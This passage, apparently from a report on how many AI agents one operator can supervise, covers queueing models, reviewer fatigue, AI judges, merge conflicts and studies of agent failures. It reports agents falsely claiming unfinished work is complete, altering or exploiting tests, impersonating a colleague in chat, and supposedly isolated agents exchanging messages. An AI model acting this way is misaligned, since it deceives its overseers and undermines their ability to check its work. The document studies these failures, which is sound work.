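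Stops that arrive together have a similar effect. If all five agents stop at once, they wait 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. This can happen when an operator starts several similar tasks at once, or when a broken build, for example, stops every agent that depends on it. For open queues, Bartolucci and Vivo point to a correction by Kingman, which replaces the 1 in the formula above with the same measure of variation for the gaps between arrivals. If that measure is 4, as it might be when requests come in clusters, exponential stops wait two and a half times as long.

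The largest rush comes after the operator has been away. If the operator takes an hour for lunch, a hypothetical agent that was working when the operator left has a 95% chance of stopping within the hour, and on average it will be idle for 41 minutes. Nearly all the agents are therefore waiting when the operator returns. Starting the agents five minutes apart in the morning spreads out the first round of stops but doesn't prevent the rush after lunch.

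### Agents that continue on a guess

Instead of stopping when it has a question, an agent can sometimes pick the most likely answer, keep working, and change course later if the operator disagrees. Agents that do this work all the time, but they also keep producing questions.

Suppose each invented agent raises a question after every 20 minutes of work and keeps working without waiting for the answer. Five agents raise 15 questions an hour, and the operator can answer 12, so the backlog grows by three an hour while the agents run. Three agents raise nine an hour, which the operator can handle, but the average question waits 15 minutes, compared with 2 when agents stop for answers. The operator then takes 5 minutes to answer, so an agent works on each guess for an average of 20 minutes before it gets an answer. All three agents are working, compared with an average of 2.2 when they stop, so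 the change is worthwhile if most guesses are right and the wrong ones are easy to undo. If a wrong guess takes the operator longer to repair than the question would have taken to answer, it uses up more of the operator's time, which is scarcer than the agents' time.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person and can search for an answer or do other work while they wait. They can also withdraw a question they have resolved on their own. When agents can do this, they ask more questions under the best policy, but the total cost is lower. The paper concludes that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention. In the invented example, if the five agents withdrew a third of their questions before the operator reached them, 10 an hour would remain and the operator could keep up.

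Its model allows at most one answer per period and treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last. People are usually available in blocks, such as a morning at the desk, and the paper notes that this would give agents a reason to have their questions ready when a block begins.

### Which stop to answer first

Operators can often tell how long a stop will take, so they can reduce the average wait by handling the shortest stops first. When a 20-second permission click and a 40-minute review arrive together, the average wait is 10 seconds if the operator takes the click first, compared with 20 minutes if the operator starts with the review. If the operator cannot tell how long each stop will take, changing the order moves the waiting from one agent to another without reducing the average.

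Deciding whether to interrupt a review is harder because the operator needs time to get back into it. Suppose a click arrives 5 minutes into the 40-minute review and resuming the review takes 3 minutes. Answering at once saves one agent 35 minutes of idleness. It delays the agent under review by a little over 3 minutes, and the other three agents by the same amount if they are also waiting. The interruption therefore saves 35 agent-minutes and loses at most about 13. Ten separate interruptions, however, would lengthen the review by more than half an hour. An operator could instead pause the review every 15 minutes and answer all the clicks that have accumulated.

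Always taking the shortest stop first can leave an agent that needs a long review waiting all afternoon while other agents keep sending requests that need only a click. Short stops are also not always the most valuable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* finds that the value of a question depends on all the other work in progress. It recommends coordinating questions centrally and counting the attention each one takes against its value, which individual agents cannot do if they don't know what the others are asking.

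### Less checking under load

The calculations so far assume that a stop takes just as long when eight agents are waiting as when none is. But operators can shorten the line by checking less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the outcome "oversight saturation", in which repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until operators approve by reflex. It describes this as a risk but doesn't measure it.

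Shorter reviews reduce the wait but miss more faults. Suppose an operator with ten agents cuts the average stop from 5 minutes to 2.5. The wait falls from 25 minutes to 6, and the number of stops handled rises from 11.9 an hour to 21.1. On the earlier detection curve, a 5-minute review finds half the faults and a 2.5-minute review finds 29%. If each run contains one fault, the operator now misses 15 faults an hour instead of 6. A log of waits and completed stops would show the improvement but not the additional missed faults.

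Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who is neither tired nor careless can arrive at this behaviour by calculation. Each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so reviewing causes more total delay when the line is longer. In their model, the best policy is to check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the loss from delaying the rest of the line by a minute, κ is how quickly reviewing removes risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. In one simulated comparison, making risky drafts more common increased the load and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error, which the reviewer would have checked before the change, would then go through unread.

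Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a similar result for software that decides which cases to send to human experts. The best threshold for sending a case rises as the backlog grows and falls as the AI becomes less reliable, even though a lower threshold lengthens the queue. Past a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold meets the safety standard without the backlog growing endlessly. The paper is purely theoretical, and the experts in it work at the same rate however many cases are waiting.

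*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewers who get worse as they review more actions. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches its capacity, which is a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the minimum by the 65th review. Turan applied the model to 125 actions proposed by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored the actions whose risk was less obvious.

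| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending every action to the reviewer is worse than sending about two-thirds of them, because harmless requests tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no human reviewers took part. The curve depends on the number of reviews but not on time, so the simulated reviewer never recovers during a quiet half hour. Using the model to set a daily limit on approval requests would first require a study measuring both decline and recovery in real people.

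Fatigue and a deliberate choice to skim both predict less checking under load, but they call for different remedies. Rest helps a tired reviewer, but not one who skims because the line is long. That reviewer would check more carefully with fewer agents. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals increased as the load per reviewer doubled, but such records can't show whether reviewers were tired or chose to skim.

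### Putting a judge in front of the operator

A second language model can check each agent's work and send poor results back before the operator sees them. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models how such a judge affects the flow of work. The judge sometimes rejects correct work, which an agent then has to redo, and sometimes passes incorrect work, which the operator still has to catch.

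They find that the value of a judge depends on which resource is scarce. When human reviewers are the bottleneck, as much work as possible should go through the judge. When agents are the bottleneck, some work should bypass the judge even if it has spare capacity, because unnecessary rework takes agents' time away from new tasks. When there are enough people to review everything, no work should go through the judge.

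Invented numbers show how this works with one operator. Suppose that 40% of the agents' results are wrong, and that the judge rejects 10% of the correct results and passes 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, it passes 54 correct and 8 wrong. The operator now sees 62 results, 87% of them correct, where before it was 100 with 60% correct. An agent also works for 20/0.62, or about 32 minutes, between visits from the operator. If the judge takes no time and the operator makes no mistakes, the machine-repair model gives the following output:

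| Agents | Correct results per hour without a judge | Correct results per hour with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

With one agent, the operator has plenty of time, so the judge only adds rework. With five agents, the judge raises output by about 10% and reduces the operator's utilization from 80% to 61%, back below the 70% limit. With ten, it raises output by more than a third.

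Lin and Zhang tested their policy in numerical experiments, without human reviewers. Their analysis is designed for large pools of agents, judges and people, in which random variations average out, and one operator with five agents is a much smaller system. They also assume that reviewers recognise every wrong result. An operator who knows that a judge has already approved the work may check it less carefully and so miss some of the 8 wrong results in 62.

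## Failures that agents do not report

Most of the calculations so far assume that an agent makes progress from when the operator leaves it until it stops. That was nearly true of the maze robots, which stood still when they could get no further, but a software agent can keep running long after it has stopped making progress.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A session log would show a 22-minute run, slightly longer than the invented agent's run.

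Failures can be harder to notice when a coding agent operates a robot. *RUIBench* (2026) used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to operate robots, and found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. A robot that has stopped moving may therefore have stopped because the agent wrongly judged the task complete.

### Four kinds of unreported failure

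A silent failure gives the operator no signal. It often comes with a false completion claim, in which the agent reports that a task is done when it is not. The first three examples below come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which collected cases from real coding sessions where a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the mistake. The fourth comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions.

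| Failure | Example | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | A repair for missing database tables discards every command that would create them | Restarting the server |
| Partial work reported as complete | One form gets the new dropdown, but two other controls on the page keep their text boxes | Going through every place the request covers |
| A test passed without solving the problem | A plugin passes a start-up test against a mock program, then hangs in the real one | Running it in the real program |
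| Misunderstood goal | The agent builds endless scrolling, but the developer wanted numbered pages | Asking the developer |

An agent can also alter a test or exploit a flaw in it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's horizon tests. The plugin passed its test in 19 milliseconds without either trick, but the test never exercised the services that the plugin needs.

An agent can misunderstand the goal and still report its work truthfully, as when it builds endless scrolling that the developer did not want and describes it accurately. Checking reports against the agent's own records will therefore miss this kind of failure, which is common. Tang and colleagues found misread intent in 26.95% of the 16,118 breakdowns they identified and inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% (a breakdown could count as both). In 44% of the cases of misread intent, the developer had left an important gap in the instructions.

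### When errors enter a run

Task horizons show whether an agent finished, but not when it went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to each failure. The runs came from six multi-agent systems working mostly on question-answering tasks. In the larger of their two collections, that error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. If steps take equally long, that is less than 4 minutes into a 20-minute run.

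In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record, such as a search result or another agent's message, contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19, they acknowledged the problem but carried on, as when an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Checks flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the problem.

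These results qualify the case for checking on an agent early. An operator who looked just after the error occurred would have found contrary evidence in 32 runs, about a third of the total. In another 36 runs, the evidence appeared only later. A single early check would miss many failures that a later check could catch, although by then the agent would have built more on the mistake.

The operator would usually have seen a finished result, because 72 of the 95 runs ended with a wrong output and only 23 with no answer. In 26 of the 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

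Claude annotated the runs by following a written protocol, and the study reports no agreement rate with human annotators. An independent comparison is moderately reassuring. In 59% of 88 runs, the error Claude marked was within one step of the one people had earlier marked as decisive. More importantly, the study covers only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain evidence that seems to contradict the agent, so an operator who stopped every run at the first apparent contradiction might interrupt many that would have succeeded.

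### How often completion reports are wrong

An operator needs to know what share of an agent's success claims are false. Many studies instead give the share of failures that agents report as successes, which can be several times higher. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. In the airline tasks, 393 of 1,797 runs failed, and the agent claimed success in 45% of those failures (about 177). If the agent also claimed success in all 1,404 runs that succeeded, about 11% of its success claims were false.

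The table converts the published figures in this way where possible.

| Source and task | Failures reported as complete | Reported completions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline service | 45% | 11% |
| Advani, retail service | 47% | 12% |
| Advani, telecom service | 3% | 0.4% |
| *RUIBench*, operating robots | 71–82% | not available |
| Smyth and colleagues, reviewing files | 80% | 63% |
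| Browser tasks with added obstacles | nearly all | 54–85% |

The file-review figures come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and used the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap. The table counts both as reports of completion.

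Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that had opened every file still missed 32%, so even a true claim of a full review was a poor guarantee of its quality.

The last row is from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which deliberately made websites misbehave. The range covers four of the six agents that worked from text. In one task, an agent submitted a return to a shop, received a fake success message, and finished without checking the order.

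Both of these high rates come from demanding tests. Smyth and colleagues designed their jobs to require thorough reading, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. Yang and colleagues came closer to everyday use by sampling 435 work reports from real coding sessions, and they found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. Some of these claims make little difference to the work. In one session, the agent correctly created four to-do items but gave the new total as 14 instead of 10. The share of wrong completions could therefore be lower than 37%, but it could also be higher, because the sample leaves out wrong work that the records give no reason to doubt.

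In Tang and colleagues' data, fixing a failure usually depended on the user noticing it. Among breakdowns whose outcome was visible in the session, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer objected and 2.99% unprompted. The study could identify a breakdown only if the developer complained in the conversation, so it omits failures that nobody noticed.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the risk an operator takes by trusting tests alone. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems with tests that automatically check whether an agent has solved them. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. The main comparison covers changes that had passed the tests.

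Reviewers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, failure to fix the problem, and breaking other code.

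Half is too high an estimate for false completion claims. A change that works but ignores the project's conventions needs revision, and the agents had only one attempt, while a human author would normally get to revise it. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On the other hand, the human-written solutions averaged about 17 changed lines, and METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests. Longer runs produce larger changes, which have more places for faults that the tests don't cover.

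An earlier METR study examined harder changes, averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff were the reviewers. The two studies differ too much to show how the rejection rate varies with the size of a change.

### The effect on fan-out

Wrong completions take up the operator's time twice: the operator sends back those that review catches, and repairs the others later. Let *q* be the share of reported completions that are wrong and *d* the share of these that review catches. If a caught error costs *c*₁ minutes and a missed one *c*₂, the average time per run is

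$$IT_{\text{eff}} = IT + q\,\bigl[d\,c_1 + (1-d)\,c_2\bigr]$$

Suppose 20% of the invented agent's completions are wrong and review catches 70% of those errors. Each caught error takes 10 minutes of the operator's time, and each missed one takes 60 minutes later. Caught errors then add 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 minutes per run, and missed ones add 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 3.6. Effective interaction time doubles from 5 minutes to 10, and fan-out falls from 5 to 20/10 + 1 = 3. A fully occupied operator can handle 6 runs an hour instead of 12.

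Only 6% of completions are both wrong and missed, but they account for almost three-quarters of the added time. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Effective interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 3 |
| Half as many completions are wrong | 7.5 minutes | 3.7 |
| A missed error costs 30 minutes | 8.2 minutes | 3.4 |
| Review misses half as many errors | 8.5 minutes | 3.4 |
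| A caught error costs 5 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 3.2 |
| A missed error costs an eight-hour day | 35.2 minutes | 1.6 |

Halving the share of wrong completions helps most, because it reduces both demands on the operator's time. Perfect review would raise fan-out only to 3.9, since the operator would still spend 10 minutes on every wrong result. The last row matters more for planning, because repairing a missed error can take anywhere from a minute to days, and that range changes fan-out more than any of the halvings.

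With the other numbers unchanged, fan-out would be 3.6 at the rates in Advani's airline tasks and just under 2 at the rate in the file reviews.

Whether longer review helps depends on how much time a missed error wastes. On the earlier detection curve, if 5 minutes of review catches 70% of wrong completions, catching 85% takes 7.9 minutes. Effective interaction time then rises to 11.4 minutes, so the extra checking takes more time than it saves. But if a missed error wastes a working day, the best review lasts about 13 minutes and catches 96%, and fan-out rises from 1.6 to about 2.

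No study in this area has measured how much of an operator's time a missed error takes. Yang and colleagues found that handling a challenged report took an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded activity, with a median of 5.57, and that one case in ten took more than 32. These figures include the time the agent spent responding or running tools, but not the gaps in which the user read, thought and typed. They also cover only errors that the user noticed and raised in the conversation, so they are more relevant to the invented 10 minutes than to the 60.

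Session logs omit most of the loss if the late repair happens in another session or a colleague does it. The log then shows 5 + 1.4 = 6.4 minutes per run and a fan-out of 4.1. Like long reviews, hour-long repairs also keep the other agents waiting.

### Independent tests

Tests are most useful when someone else wrote them and the agent cannot edit them. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could inspect the state of the service, and the agent falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. This suggests that an outside check can help a lot, but Advani cautions that this was only one setting of its kind, so something else about the tasks may explain the low rate.

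A test can check the wrong thing, however. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded its work to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. *RUIBench* checked individual robot actions, such as whether the gripper had grasped an object. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the share of failures in which it claimed to have finished from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced the share to 75.0%, but the robots did not complete more tasks.

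OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, and that such tests can reject a different but correct solution. An operator then spends time on an agent whose work was correct.

### Evidence attached to reports

An agent can attach evidence to a completion report, such as test output or a screenshot, so that the operator doesn't have to search the session for it. This reduces review time if the evidence matches the claim. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the result came from the older version, which was still running. Useful evidence has to identify the version it came from, and the operator has to check that this is the right version.

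Software can make some of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks whether the record of the run supports each claim in a report. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to look for any. About 91% of the claims the detector flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the simple request. The group's categories of false claims shaped both the detector and the study, so the detector's results may match the annotations more closely than they would match an outsider's.

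Advani's results for AI judges were much worse. Advani measured the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5. No combination of five judge models and five ways of asking exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, because the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. The judges were older models and did not have to check each claim separately, so the two studies don't conflict. Advani's results do suggest that asking a second model whether the work looks finished is a weak check.

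A detector saves the most operator time if it returns faulty work directly to the agent. Suppose that in the invented example it catches 87% of the wrong completions and raises no false alarms, and that the agent fixes everything it catches without help. Then only 2.6% of completions are wrong when they reach the operator, effective interaction time is 5.65 minutes, and fan-out recovers to 4.5. If the operator instead had to spend 10 minutes on each alert, fan-out would be 3.7. It is optimistic to assume that the agent can fix every error the detector catches. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) used a vision model to judge from screenshots whether computer-use agents had finished their tasks, with up to 73% accuracy. Passing the model's feedback to the agents raised their success rate by a relative 27%, but many failures remained.

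### Random audits

An audit is a thorough check of a few completed tasks that the operator has already accepted. Of these remedies, only an audit measures how many errors ordinary review misses. Random selection matters because a confident report gives the operator no reason to suspect an error.

Auditing is a slow way to catch errors. In the invented example, the operator accepts 86% of completions at first review, and about 7% of those are wrong. Auditing one accepted task in ten, at 30 minutes each, takes an average of 2.6 minutes per run. It finds one missed error in every 167 runs and saves 50 minutes each time, or 0.3 minutes per run. Audits are therefore worth the time only if the operator learns enough from them to make up the difference.

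Estimating the error rate from audits also takes a while. Thirty audits would find about two errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 22%. An operator could audit heavily after changing models or starting a new kind of task, then cut back once the results are steady.

The content of a report can help an operator decide whether to check it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the records of the work. All nine reports that the records did not support were claims of completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial work or failure. Twenty-one reports are too few to rule out that around 13% of such reports are false, but an operator with limited time should use it to check claims of success.

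### Calibrated requests for help

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results. For example, it is right on about 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure. Such an agent could ask for a check when in doubt and otherwise leave the operator alone. If the invented agent flagged half of its wrong completions and nothing else, the flagged ones would take 10 minutes each with no risk of a late repair, and fan-out would rise from 3 to about 3.4.

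Current agents only partly meet this standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In the browser tasks with added obstacles, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared the task complete in only about 65% of runs, while four other agents did so in nearly all. This spared the operator some false claims, but when the two Claude models did declare completion, they were still wrong 55% and 58% of the time.

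A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In 14 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an agent expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and the other agents did nothing about it. A human operator can also easily miss a line like that near the end of a long report, so an agent should escalate a serious doubt.

### Human colleagues and better models

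Agents can fairly be compared with human teams, which managers supervise even though people also report work as finished when it isn't. But these studies don show whether agents misreport more often than people do, because none of them checked people's reports against records of their work. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes, but that rate measures disagreement about quality rather than honesty.

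A manager of people is under less pressure than an operator of agents, mainly because people report less often. Suppose a colleague works an eight-hour day between reports, 20% of the reports are wrong, and checking and repairing each piece of work takes six times as long as for the invented agent. Effective interaction time is then 60 minutes, and the formula gives 480/60 + 1 = 9 people. The operator can manage only three agents with the same error rate. A manager also learns whose reports need checking, while an operator may have to relearn this with each new model.

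Evidence that newer models misreport less is mixed. The largest improvement comes from an Anthropic test in which a model summarises a prepared record of coding work containing failures a user would probably overlook. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the later Claude Fable 5. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, however, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 75%. Anthropic's test is easier because the model only has to describe failures in a finished record, not admit after a long job that it skipped part of the work.

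Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within a family were more honest about incomplete work. But more capable models can still make fewer false reports by finishing more of the work. Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of runs and Sonnet 5, a less capable model, in 25%. As a result, 46% of Fable 5's reports of completion were wrong, compared with 71% of Sonnet 5's. This improves fan-out, because *q* falls whether a model finishes more work or reports more honestly. The gain may disappear if the operator gives a better model harder tasks.

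Real sessions show a similar pattern over time. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the remainder. However, terminal sessions became more common later in the period and had fewer breakdowns per message than code editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132), which would lower the overall rate even if no agent improved. The growth in the share of self-reporting problems was not statistically significant within either type of session.

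METR's maintainer study provides no evidence that the gap between passing tests and acceptable work is closing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval, though the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only the models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because a grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the work was done. They did not test this explanation. They note that OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to such grading, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of the file reviews they did not finish.

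## Agents that interfere with each other or fail together

The fan-out formula assumes that agents are independent, so one agent's mistake affects only its own task. Agents that share a project can break this assumption in two ways. They interfere when one agent's work harms another's, for example when both rewrite the same function or one deletes data that the other is testing against. Their failures are correlated when a common cause, such as a mistake in an instructions file they all read, makes them fail together more often than independent agents would. An operator can reduce interference by dividing the work differently, but agents on unrelated tasks can still fail together.

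### Conflicting edits

Git, a version control system, reports a merge conflict when it cannot combine two changes, usually because both alter the same lines. Using data from December 2024 to July 2025, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked for agents' pull requests that were open at the same time in the same public project, and replayed the merge for one pair per project. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from a single agent product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of the 115 pairs from two different products. In about 42% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, or both had created the same file with different contents.

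The two groups of pairs come from different projects, so the gap between their rates doesn't show that mixing products causes conflicts. Neither rate predicts how often one operator's agents will conflict. A pull request can stay open for weeks, so the agents in a pair may not have worked at the same time. An operator who assigns tasks in separate parts of the code should also see fewer conflicts.

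Larger changes conflict with the main code more often. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests and found conflicts in about 10% of the group with a median of 2 changed lines, compared with nearly 30% of the group with a median of 25. Longer runs usually produce larger changes, so they probably cause more conflicts as well as longer reviews. The overall conflict rate was 27.67%, which is probably too high for agents' work in general, because the sample contains only unmerged pull requests and a conflict is one reason not to merge.

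### The number of pairs

Any two agents can conflict, and *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents form 10 pairs, and ten agents form 45. If every pair conflicts at the same rate, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of conflicts.

In the invented example, each pair of agents has a 20% chance of conflict per round of runs, close to Xu and colleagues' rate for a single product, and each conflict takes 10 minutes of the operator's time. The last column is for agents that stop in perfect rotation.

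| Agents | Pairs | Conflicts per round | Operator's time per run | Fan-out formula gives | Finished runs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 minutes | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 7 minutes | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 8 minutes | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 9 minutes | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 28 | 5.6 | 12 minutes | 2.7 | 5.0 |

In this case, the fifth agent reduces output because the conflicts it causes take more of the operator's time than its work is worth. With eight agents, the operator finishes only slightly more than with two. Without interference, adding a sixth agent would not change output.

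The table overstates the problem if agents can resolve conflicts themselves, as they probably can when two changes differ only in formatting. In larger groups, three changes may fail together even though every pair works, so the table understates the problem there.

Robotics researchers had already seen that coordination limits fan-out. If two robots push a box together and the operator steers each by hand, the operator must always attend to one or the other and has no time for a third.

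### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Two changes can also merge without conflict and still not work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a price service by caching recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear the cached price whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a way to update many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change is correct alone, but the bulk update doesn't clear the cache, so a customer sees 100 after the price has dropped to 80.

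Agents that write parts of the same program may choose incompatible designs. *The Specification Gap* (2026) shows two agents that store the same student records differently, one as a list and the other as a dictionary. Code that appends an entry to the list fails on the dictionary.

Xia and colleagues built tasks from 12 real helper functions in Django, a web framework, and changed each helper while an agent was writing code that used it. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short message describing the completed change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But when agents worked on pairs of tasks from Django's history, combining their work caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs.

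Neither result estimates how often such failures occur in everyday work. Xia and colleagues designed the first set of tasks to cause failures. The second set came from historical changes that developers had already reviewed and merged, so the developers had probably made the tasks compatible. The experiments do show that an operator needs to have the tests for both tasks run on the combined code, because each agent's tests pass on its own copy.

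### What separate working copies prevent

To isolate agents from each other, developers often give each one its own Git worktree, a separate copy of the project's files that shares the project's history. An agent then cannot overwrite another's unfinished file or run its tests on another's half-finished change.

Giving each agent a separate copy of the code works better than asking agents not to interfere with each other. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches in a system where a manager agent divides the work.

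| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents in a shared copy, told to avoid interference | Several agents in separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, with an explicit file structure | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench, without one | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

The agents in a shared copy did slightly worse than one agent alone when there was no clear file structure to divide among them. They did better on both benchmarks with separate copies.

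However, separate copies only postpone some conflicts. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that they isolate files during the work but do not establish that the planned changes are compatible. The operator learns of a conflict at the merge, after both agents have done their work and possibly after reviewing both results. Merging small changes often reveals conflicts earlier, but it adds stops.

Worktrees separate only files. If two agents start a web server on the same network port, one server fails to start, or one agent tests its work against the other's server. If they share a test database, one agent's cleanup can delete records that the other is about to read. These failures are hard to diagnose because neither agent's code contains the cause. An operator can avoid them by giving each agent its own port and database, or its own virtual machine, though this takes more setup.

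Even deliberate separation can fail: METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during an incident in July.

### Two agents or one

Agents that know about each other could in principle coordinate, as human colleagues do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but touch overlapping code. Two agents each implement one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

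Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 that split two features between them succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that implemented both. Messages between the agents took up as much as 20% of their steps. They reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

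Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, and the partner proceeded as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Because the agents worked in separate copies, the partner could not check such promises. Conflicts were less common when an agent's first message contained a plan (29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise).

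On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would happen without any interference, since more features have to work. If each feature worked independently 83% of the time, all of them would work in 68.6% of cases with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that larger groups interfere more. But if every pair of agents had an independent 68.6% chance of being compatible, success would fall to 32% with three agents and 10% with four. The true rates for these tasks seem to lie between the two estimates, so counting pairs may overstate how fast the problem grows, although 46 tasks are too few to settle it.

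The difficulty persists with newer models. *Relic* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the benchmark's tasks. One agent solved 26, two agents working as peers solved 13, and two agents using the paper's own coordination system solved 28, only two more than one agent alone.

These tasks were designed to overlap, and most work that an operator assigns at the same time probably overlaps less. The results still suggest giving closely connected features to a single agent. If three of an operator's five tasks change the same code, the operator then has work for only three agents at once, even with enough attention for five.

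### Shared services

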